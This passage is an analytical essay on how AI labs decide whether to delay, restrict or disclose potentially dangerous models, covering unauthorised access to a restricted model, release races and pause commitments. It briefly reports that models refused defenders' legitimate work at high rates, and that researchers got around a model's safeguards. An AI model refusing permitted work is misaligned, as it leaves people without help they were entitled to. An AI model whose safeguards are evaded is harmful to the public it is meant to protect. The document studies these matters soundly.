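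### Leaks and stolen access

Restricting access to trusted users fails if other people get in. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post, describes how members of a Discord group reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* also links to a report of unauthorised access. Both sources are weak, but the method is simple, and every additional partner adds people who might let outsiders in by mistake.

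Suppose that, in the running example, a leak would let all of the harm through, while restricted access without a leak would let through a tenth of it. Restricted access is then better than waiting only if the chance of a leak is below one in six.

Unauthorized access to a model on the lab's own service is less serious than theft of its weights, because the lab can cut off the access but can't recall the weights. Partners also accumulate lists of unfixed flaws, which a thief could use without the model. A lab should therefore ask its partners to protect their findings as carefully as their passwords.

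### People who are left out

Restrictions also hurt honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, sometimes in work unrelated to security.

Organisations that run their own unusual software lose the most from restricted access. A water company with a 20-year-old control system gains little when Google repairs its browser, and may lack the staff to apply for a special access programme. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help for essential services. This addresses the cost of access and part of the skills shortage, but a small utility still has to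 find time to use the help.

Charnock and colleagues found that independent testers often get too little access even to ordinary models. A restricted release can shut them out completely, and the lab then loses the people most likely to notice its mistakes.

Restricting access also lets a lab favour some companies over others. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of Anthropic's launch partners, sell security products, so early access may have helped them against competitors that Anthropic did not invite. All the launch partners were based in the United States. There were good reasons to start with companies whose software billions of people use, and those are mostly American. But a lab has an interest in pleasing large customers, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it chose a partner for safety or for business. Favouritism is easier to detect when applications are open and the lab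 publishes its criteria. Verified-user programmes come closer to this.

### What selected users can't reveal

The evidence from a restricted release comes from people the lab chose because it trusted them. They can show what skilled users get out of a model, which is often more than the lab's own tests found. They can also show which legitimate requests the safeguards block.

Trials with selected partners reveal very little about misuse. If a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would have only a 1% chance of leading to an attack during the trial, then a trial without an attack should lower the lab's estimate only to 19.8%.

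Partners may not test the safeguards that the public will face either. They had used Mythos Preview for two months to search for software flaws, which gave them little reason to attack its safeguards. Amazon had been a partner since April, yet the government learned within three days of Fable 5's public release that Amazon researchers had found a way around that model's safeguards. Before widening access, a lab should pay people to attack the exact version it plans to release. It can also admit users in groups that increasingly resemble the public, and decide beforehand what it wants to learn from each group.

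### Pressure to widen access

Restricted access keeps the option of a full release open but also creates a group of people who want one. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Astra's gradual launch frustrated users, and that Altman apologised and promised wider access soon. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 partly as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards.

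Labs may also restrict access for other reasons. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the limited start would give the company time to add computing capacity for Astra, "a very large model". A shortage of computers is a legitimate reason for a slow launch, but the shortage ends when the new machines arrive, whether or not the lab has answered the safety questions.

The loss from giving way to pressure to release the model fully can exceed the gain from restricted access. If the lab in the running example released the model fully in the second period whatever the test showed, that period would be worth 10 − 16 = −6, and the total would be −3.6. With the good test, restricted access is better than waiting only if the chance that the lab gives way is below about 19%. This assumes that a lab would find it easier to resist the pressure if it had released nothing, which seems likely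 because nobody would depend on the model yet.

Labs have widened access much more often than they have narrowed it. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April, then released a public version with safeguards in June. By November 30 it had opened a newer model, Mythos 5.2, to verified security teams in the US public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). OpenAI began with a few Daybreak organisations in September and added a more specialised model for security researchers in November (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*).

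The labs have also tightened some restrictions, mostly by adding conditions rather than removing users. From September 1, OpenAI required individual Daybreak members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Astra completes 2.4% of ordinary users' proof-of-concept requests, down from 5% for the previous model. Anthropic added a stricter filter to Fable 5 after the Amazon researchers' discovery.

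In these cases, approved users lost access as a group only in June 2026, when the US government's order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. So there is little evidence that a lab would choose to withdraw a model from paying users because of an unclear result. A lab that plans to rely on restricted access should start with a group small enough that it would be willing to cut them off, and tell them from the start which findings would end their access.

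## Should a lab announce a finding it is not sure of?

A lab that delays or restricts a model usually has to explain why, and the explanation hints at what the model may be able to do. The lab can't take that hint back by issuing a correction later. Silence is easier to reverse because the lab can still announce the finding later, but by then others will have lost time they could have used to prepare.

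Suppose hospitals have about six months to replace a vulnerable system before attackers learn to exploit it. If a lab waits two weeks for a decisive test, it uses up about 8% of that time and may spare the hospitals a false alarm, but if it waits five months, the hospitals have only one month left to replace the system.

### What to disclose, and to whom

A lab can tell different people different amounts. At a minimum, it can say that a model may be near a capability threshold. It can also describe the test and the score, which lets others judge how strong the evidence is. Technical details, such as a working attack or a laboratory procedure, are the most dangerous to share because they save an attacker the research, though they also help a defender develop a fix.

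| Who hears of the finding | What they can do with it | Main risk of telling them |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Warn the operators of vital systems; compare the finding with secret intelligence | Officials may want to exploit a weakness or control the research |
| Outside evaluators | Repeat the test and look for errors | Leaks |
| Other labs | Check their own models for the same ability | They learn what to aim for |
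| Affected defenders | Repair their systems | Leaks, which become likelier as the group grows |
| The public | Prepare, and judge the lab's response | Attackers read the announcement too |

How much detail a lab should share depends on the danger. A software company needs to see a flaw to fix it. A vaccine maker may need to know which virus a model could help someone build, but not the instructions the model gave.

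### The case for telling people early

Defenders can use the time that an early announcement gives them. A hospital, for example, can start replacing old software without knowing how any particular attack works. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

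Outsiders can also check the result, which is especially useful when the lab is unsure, though some results are easier to check than others. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, because it takes only a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that the proof covers the statement that matters.

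Announcing early also lets outsiders judge what the lab does next. OpenAI announced its unconfirmed result about Astra within a day, so people could compare the company's later steps with its framework. If it had said nothing until the release, they would have learned of the delay only from OpenAI's account, if at all.

### The case for keeping quiet

Even a vague announcement can help an attacker decide where to look. Suppose a criminal group could spend $1 million searching for a kind of attack that would earn it $10 million. The search is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%. If a lab's announcement raises the group's estimate of that chance from 5% to 20%, the group will start searching, even though it has learned no technical details. A rival lab or a foreign government may respond the same way.

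False alarms also make people stop listening to warnings. If a lab announces every finding that has a 20% chance of being real, about four in five of its warnings will be false. If each false alarm leads a tenth of those still listening to stop, only about 66% will still be listening when a real warning follows four false ones. A lab can reduce this loss by stating the probability, since readers should then expect most such warnings to be false, but many readers will remember only the warning.

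Finally, people may suspect that the announcement is marketing, because warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince investors that their businesses are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are acceptably safe. This suspicion is a reason to let outside evaluators confirm a finding before the lab publicises it, but a weak reason to hide a real danger from people who could do something about it.

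### When any one of several labs can publish

Several labs may have the same finding, and any one of them can make it public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, and each follows its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best. The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and is more likely than the others to have overestimated the benefits.

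Suppose five labs hold a finding whose publication would do a net harm of 10. Each lab judges independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would help. If only one lab had the finding, the chance of publication would be 10% and the average harm 1. With five labs, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the average harm is 4.1, even though each lab's chance of error is the same.

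Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage actors from going ahead alone. The labs could, for instance, agree to publish only if most of them are in favour. The table shows how such rules perform in the example, assuming that each lab is also 10% likely to oppose publishing a finding that would do good.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful finding comes out | Chance that a useful finding stays secret |
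|---|---|---|
| Any one lab may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

If every lab has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group makes the opposite mistake just as often. Requiring a majority makes both mistakes much less common, but only because the labs err independently. If they all relied on the same adviser and made the same mistakes, every rule in the table would fail 10% of the time.

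A careful lab can partly correct for the curse on its own. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares it with the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder often pays too much. Bidders who know this bid less. Similarly, a lab can lower its confidence when others with the same evidence have not published. Suppose publication is equally likely to do good or harm, and each lab judges correctly 90% of the time. A lab that favours publication should be 90% confident that it would do good. If it then learns that two other labs studied the same evidence and decided against publishing, its confidence should fall to 10%.

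*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that groups whose members act separately don't necessarily suffer from the unilateralist's curse. But a lab can correct for the curse only if it knows that others have the finding and why they kept it to themselves. It can learn little from their silence if they never looked for the finding or were protecting a product launch.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. People who publish against the wishes of their peers are sometimes the only ones who are right. The curse therefore seems a better reason to consult others before an irreversible disclosure than to give them a veto over it.

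### When every lab keeps quiet

Secrecy can also hide a danger from the labs themselves. Suppose three labs have trained similar models, and each thinks there is a 20% chance that models of this kind are dangerous. Each runs a weak test that flags 60% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, and all three models are flagged. A lab that knows only its own result should raise its estimate to 33%. If the labs shared their results, each should raise its estimate to 67%, provided the tests don't share a flaw. Without sharing, each lab might reasonably carry on with a model it would not release if it knew the other two results.

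The labs could have this exchange privately, which avoids most of the risk of helping attackers. Whether competitors will cooperate is a separate problem.

### What outsiders learn from silence

Outsiders also draw conclusions when a lab says nothing. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a lab would publish a reassuring result within a week 90% of the time but a worrying one only 30% of the time. If the week passes without news, they should raise their estimate of the danger to about 64%.

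Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models a firm that controls how often it publishes. The firm privately knows the state of its technology and reputation, z, which drifts and fluctuates at random. At each publication the public sees a noisy signal,

y = z + ε,

where ε is an error that averages zero. The firm sets λ, the rate at which publications arrive, and λ = 0 means silence. Customers adopt the product once their estimate of z is high enough.

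The firm also has two ways to change z. A "patch", such as a price change or some extra training, is cheap and easy to reverse. A "pivot", such as a new base model, costs more and is harder to reverse. The firm patches when z falls to a lower trigger level, pivots when z rises to an upper one, and does neither in between.

When the firm is close to such a decision, a noisy result could make the public's estimate jump. If pausing publication is cheap enough, Buhai finds, the firm does best to announce a short quiet period, act, and then resume publishing. Three predictions follow:

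- firms publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release, and those results vary less, then both jump at the release;
- the published results settle at one level after patches and at another after pivots;
- debt does not affect when a firm patches, if patches are easy to reverse, but it can distort pivots to a limited extent.

The first prediction is worrying for safety because outsiders would get the least information just before the decisions that are hardest to undo. But a dip in publications would be weak evidence for the model, since staff preparing a launch may be too busy to write reports.

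The model also assumes that the public can see when the firm has switched off publication, so they infer nothing from its silence, and that the firm can choose when to publish but can't slant what it publishes. But labs don't usually announce when they stop publishing, and they can choose which results to emphasise. A lab could move closer to Buhai's assumptions by fixing a publication date before it runs a test and keeping to it whatever the result. Outsiders would then have no reason to read anything into its silence before that date.

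### The cryptography findings of 2026

The labs had to make a hard decision about what to disclose when their unreleased models found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three labs had been discussing their progress privately with the US government since the summer. The labs had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

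The public learned of the findings on December 2, when the NSA, the US agency that protects government communications and breaks foreign codes, and two other federal bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately called for the move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers, to speed up immediately. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued this warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

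According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the two vague notices left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. Bitcoin plunged and the shares of security companies soared. Existing rumours that AI was close to solving a famous mathematical problem with implications for encryption also contributed to the reaction. On November 30, Anthropic had also published a separate, theoretical attack on some of the new post-quantum methods, which many people confused with the secret findings.

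On December 5, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had found the weaknesses separately and promptly reported them to the US government. The findings did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the November research and were not an immediate threat. The companies had restricted access to the findings, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also moved up the replacement of their own encryption to the first half of 2027.

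They did not name the affected algorithms, and outsiders tried to identify them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes one cryptographer who inferred a likely target from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance, and another who passed on what a source had told him. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, writes that without those details, speculation became increasingly dire. Soghoian worries most that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and break important systems.

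Withholding the methods was sensible, because they could have given someone with enough computing power a head start on building an attack while organisations were still replacing their encryption. Withholding the names is harder to judge. The advice is much the same whichever algorithm is weak, and Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption still wanted businesses to move quickly. But an organisation that can't replace everything at once would like to know where to start. And if outsiders can guess the name from official advice, a foreign intelligence agency can too, so secrecy mainly keeps the name from ordinary defenders. A first notice should certainly include information that helps defenders and gives attackers almost nothing, such as which standards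 remain safe and which published research is unrelated.

Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attacks on HAWK and weakened AES in detail and explains that neither affected any system in use. Attackers had nothing to gain from the details, but cryptographers could use them to check the attacks and build stronger schemes.

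Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, draws a similar distinction in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). Goldwasser supports careful disclosure when people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems, but opposes slowing the research itself. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. But two labs found such weaknesses separately within months, which supports the argument because it suggests that a third probably can too.

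The argument is weaker when a lab's security is poor, because doing the research creates something to steal. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China might take this work. The argument also depends on defenders having something better to switch to. Cryptographers had already designed replacements for the older algorithms, but nobody can replace the human immune system, so the public could do much less in response to an early finding about biological weapons.

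Telling the government also had consequences. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the labs to pause this line of work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut the research down and wanted a "first look" at any future findings. The NSA breaks codes, so it may prefer that some weaknesses stay unfixed. Soghoian would rather have NIST, the civilian body that sets encryption standards, speak for the government. He also wants independent cryptographers to receive briefings and be free to discuss them.

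### What the law requires

Laws in California and New York set a minimum for what the largest developers of frontier models must disclose. European Union rules do the same for developers of general-purpose models that the EU considers a systemic risk.

| Law | Risk assessments | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a summary with each new frontier model; regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Report to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
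| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | Report to the state within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred |
| The EU's AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; developers that follow the EU's voluntary code also give regulators a report on each model | Report "without undue delay"; the code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

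An unclear test result on an unreleased model falls largely outside the public parts of these rules. It is not normally an "incident", because the definitions mostly require that harm or loss of control has already happened. In California, it may reach the state in the lab's summary of risks from internal use, which by default is due every three months. That is slow for a finding that could matter within weeks. California also lets developers remove details from published documents to protect security. A lab there can often keep an uncertain finding private, but the state forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the lab can't tell the public that it found nothing.

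### A graded order of disclosure

Since a lab can always tell more people later, it should normally start with a small group and widen it as the evidence or the need grows. Suppose a confidential warning to defenders would prevent 10 units of harm if the danger is real, but would cause 0.2 units through leaks and wasted work whether or not it is. The warning is worth giving if the chance of danger is above 2%. Suppose a public warning would prevent 20 units but cause 2. Going public would then prevent another 10 units if the danger is real and cause another 1.8 either way, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 18%.

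| Who hears, and what | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators: the test and its full results | The result is unclear and could change what the lab does |
| Government and other labs: that a threshold may be near, and what kind of evidence points to it | A credible chance of severe harm, especially if other models may have the same ability |
| Affected defenders: what to protect, with enough detail to do it | They can act on the warning, and the harm they could prevent outweighs the risk of a leak |
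| The public: a general warning | Many people need to act, or the news is likely to leak anyway |
| The public: the test method and scores | Outsiders need to check the lab's conclusion, and the description would not help anyone cause the harm |
| The public: the technical detail | Defenders have finished their repairs, or nobody uses the affected system |

A lab may have to skip steps. If criminals are already using an attack, secrecy mainly protects them, and the lab should warn everyone who can defend themselves. For biological weapons, the last step may never be justified, because there may be no fix to wait for.

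A public warning should state how likely the lab thinks the danger is, what people should do about it, and when the lab will next report. The lab should then report on that date even if it has learned nothing new. If the warning turns out to be a false alarm, the lab should announce that as prominently as it announced the warning.

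## Does waiting keep its value when rivals keep moving?

While a lab waits for a test result, a competitor may release a similar model first. Economists call this pre-emption, and the risk of it makes the option to act later worth less. Fear of pre-emption can lead a lab to release a model it would otherwise have held back for testing.

### What a rival does to the value of waiting

Suppose the lab in the running example can wait for the good test (5% misses, 10% false alarms). Without rivals, waiting is worth 6.5 and releasing now is worth 4. If a rival releases first, it takes most of the customers, and the lab's benefit from releasing later falls from 10 to 2. The lab then has a 73% chance of getting that benefit and a 1% chance of causing the harm of 80, so waiting is worth 0.73 × 2 − 0.01 × 80 = 0.66.

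If q is the chance that the rival moves first, waiting is worth 6.5 − 5.84q. Releasing now is better when q is above about 43%.

A quicker test reduces this chance. If the rival is equally likely to release in any of the next 20 weeks, there is a 50% chance that it releases before a ten-week test ends, but only a 10% chance with a two-week test. Restricted access also helps. A lab that serves selected users during the test gets 8.9 without rivals, so it does better than it would with an immediate full release unless q is above about 84%.

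The 43% figure assumes that a lab releasing now keeps its whole second-period benefit even if the rival arrives later. If the rival's arrival would cut that benefit from 10 to 6, releasing now would be worth 4 − 4q, and waiting would be better no matter how likely the rival was to move first. The lab therefore needs to estimate how much it gains by being first, which may be much less than it loses to competition in general. If customers can easily switch to a better model, being first gives the lab little lasting advantage.

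Pre-emption also matters less to the public than to the lab. If the rival's customers get much the same service, most of the benefit the lab loses goes to someone else. But a rival's release can make waiting less useful. If the rival's model is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards, attackers can use that one, and the lab prevents little harm by holding back its own. A lab should be slow to assume this, because it rarely knows what a rival's model can do or how well the rival's filters work.

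### When the lab bears little of the harm

Even a lab with no rivals may ignore a test if other people would suffer most of the harm. Suppose the lab in the running example would bear only a tenth of the 80, or 8, through lawsuits and lost customers. If the good test raises an alarm, the estimated chance of danger rises from 20% to about 70%. The lab's expected cost from a release is then 0.70 × 8, or about 5.6, which is still less than its benefit of 10. The lab would release the model whatever the test showed, so the test is worth nothing to it.

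| Share of the harm the lab bears | Value to the lab of releasing now | Value to the lab of waiting for the good test | Expected cost to the lab of releasing after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 12 | 6.9 | 28 |
| 100% | 4 | 6.5 | 56 |

The lab would withhold a model that failed the test if it bore more than about 18% of the harm, but it would wait for the test only if it bore more than about 84%. A lab that bore half the harm would therefore withhold a model it knew had failed, but would release the model rather than give up a period of benefit to find out. With a 20% chance that a rival moves first, the lab would wait only if it bore more than about 91% of the harm.

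### A model of a race in which everyone loses

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies an extreme version of this situation. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. If the AGI is misaligned, both suffer the same catastrophe, whichever of them deployed it. The model uses these quantities:

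- V, the value of the AGI, and I, the cost of the investment;
- π, the chance that the AGI is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research;
- S, the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second;
- D, the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe.

The leader gets L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower gets F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so a player prefers to lead once V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only when V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

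Suppose I is 1, D is 100, π is 90% and the winner takes everything. A player prefers to lead when V is above 1.1, but deployment has a positive value only when V is above 12.2. If V is 5, leading is worth 4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5 and following is worth −10, so both players try to lead. Doubling D raises the threshold for deployment to have a positive value from 12.2 to 23.3, but the threshold for leading stays at 1.1. A worse catastrophe therefore deters neither player and widens the range of V in which both try to lead even though deployment has a negative value.

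Tan concludes that "warning shots" (limited disasters that alert people to the danger) won't stop the race. They may raise everyone's estimate of D, but D doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. They could even speed up a player that thinks its rival is careless. If the rival's AGI would be only 80% safe, following would be worth −20, so the player has more reason to go first. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work partly in this way, though at most one of them can be running the safest lab.

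These results depend on the assumption that if one player doesn't deploy now, the other will. If both held back, each would get 0, which is better than −6.5. Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes players before a race begins, whereas a rival already in a race will accelerate by default. That may be true of some rivals, but it is an assumption, and OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026.

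The risk of catastrophe also affects the choice again if one player's restraint gives the other more time. If the rival deployed later, with an AGI that was 95% safe, following would be worth −5, which is better than leading. Few AI markets are winner-takes-all, and if the second player got 40% of the value, neither would rush to lead until V reached about 5.6.

Tan's model is less useful for deciding how long a lab should wait. It uses real-options terms but compares payoffs at a single moment, and Tan leaves the value of waiting to future research.

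Events in 2026 count against the strongest version of the claim about warning shots. In his September essay, Amodei said that the Hugging Face break-in and the faster progress of AI since the summer had convinced him to slow down. OpenAI stopped some of its training after the break-in. These responses lasted weeks and set the labs back far less than losing a race would, so they don't show that a warning would stop a lab that was close to winning. Tan accepts that a warning shot can work if it leads governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose.

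Tan proposes two such changes. Under the first, each player would post a large sum before deploying and lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan puts the required sum at 2D, because each of the two players would lose D in a catastrophe, and concedes that nobody could post this much. But in Tan's equations, the player loses the sum only if the AGI proves to be misaligned. Under the rule as described, the player would lose it for any uncertified deployment, so 2(1 − π)D would be enough, which is 20 instead of 200 in the numerical example.

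The second change is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that redistributes the winner's profits. In the numerical example, the second player would have to receive about 48% of the value for the suicide region to disappear. A company that expects to win is unlikely to agree to that. Tan also considers inspections, which would calm both players while neither was close to AGI. Once AGI was close, inspections could lead a player who saw that its rival was about to finish to deploy an unsafe system first.

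### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its safety policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3 of the policy replaced this with two lists. The first covers steps the company plans to take whatever its rivals do, such as keeping at least its existing protections against biological misuse. The second covers stronger measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone.

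Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful companies would also lose their ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Its announcement gave other reasons: its test results had been ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could build some of the strongest safeguards alone. RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights, for example, would probably require help from national security agencies.

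The current policy still has Anthropic respond to its competitors in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
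| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" corresponds to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with an AI co-author, quotes a November 10 stock-market filing in which Anthropic says it has met that threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models, and said it did not consider its newest released model to have met it.

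Anthropic may therefore be close to meeting the first half of the first condition, but it is unlikely to meet the second half because the leading US companies are so close together. The second condition requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. Its promises to delay may therefore never take effect. In other cases, the company promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

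In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund set out the arguments on both sides. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny, and keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company admits to high risk and then justifies a release will have much less effect. Other companies may also copy the weaker promise without copying Anthropic's new Risk Reports.

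Williams and Freund argue in the new policy's favour that the old promise was never as firm as it sounded. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version widened this to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They conclude that honesty about these limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

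That is a good argument against an unconditional promise, but a weaker one for the new default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors fell short. It now starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. So when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, its default is now to go ahead with the weaker safeguards instead of keeping the strong ones.

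### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework keeps the older kind of default. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

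These conditions make the clause harder to misuse than a general appeal to competition. A rumour that a rival is about to launch would not be enough, and outsiders would learn that OpenAI had lowered its requirements. But OpenAI makes all the judgements itself, and it only has to stay "more protective" than the rival, so one company with very poor safeguards could give OpenAI grounds to weaken its own considerably. The clause covers which safeguards a model needs, so it gives little guidance on whether to wait for a test when a rival may release first.

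### Fixed rules or later judgement

A lab that decides later can use what it has learned, including what its rivals have done. But by then its managers will have a finished model to sell and will be under pressure from investors and customers. In the running example, we can compare a fixed rule never to release a flagged model with a policy that lets managers overrule the test.

With the good test, there is an 8% chance that the model is safe but flagged, and a 19% chance that it is dangerous and flagged. Managers who could recognise every false alarm would gain 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 over the fixed rule. But releasing a dangerous model brings a net loss of 70, so dismissing just 6% of the correct alarms would cancel that gain. With the poor test, recognising every false alarm would gain 2.4, and managers could dismiss about 21% of correct alarms before they did worse than the rule.

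A lab should therefore make its firmest commitments where it trusts the test, and leave more room for judgement where alarms are often wrong. Its commitments should also be firmer for steps it can't reverse.

A public rule also gives rivals less reason to hurry, because they know the lab will wait for a test. But a rival could respond by moving first, which is why Anthropic makes its promises depend on what other labs do. Such promises are useful only if the labs can check on each other. Even a lab that can't promise to pause can decide in advance who may depart from its default response and when it will publish the reasons.

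### Agreeing to pause together

If rivals pause at the same time, none of them falls behind by waiting. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one developer's model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests, the developer should pause certain work and notify the others, which would then pause related work. They would resume once they had studied the danger and met agreed safety conditions. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests all their models, or a legal requirement.

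Such an arrangement needs a careful definition of failure, because one false alarm could stop everyone. If five labs each tested a safe model with a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 41%. A first alarm should therefore start a short pause in the riskiest work while someone else repeats the test, with a longer pause only if the second result agrees.

Competition law is another obstacle, since companies that agree to hold back their products may be acting as a cartel. In the second step of Amodei's September plan, companies in democratic countries would set common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. His third step is to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

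### Evaluators inside the company

An agreement or a law will work only if someone can check that labs are keeping to it. Amodei's plan therefore starts by giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to employees', so that they can examine training as well as finished models and report incidents. Anthropic has already begun doing this on its own.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that giving outside evaluators desks at a company doesn't make them regulators. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if the company's funders paid them well, they would hardly be independent.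 Karpf compares the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with the energy company Enron.

There is some evidence that outsiders can disagree with a lab in public. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to the unredacted text, and Zinner reports that METR thought the public version understated how much AI progress had accelerated. METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. But Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from passing on some of the company's forecasts. Publishing a disagreement also gives outsiders much less power than being able to stop a training run. Embedded evaluators can make it harder for a lab to hide a broken promise, but somebody else has to impose consequences for breaking it.

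### Making labs pay for harm

Liability deals with the harm a lab would otherwise leave to others. In his November essay, Amodei argues that AI laws should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, and that complying with those laws should not protect a company from being sued. He also thinks liability alone can't ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

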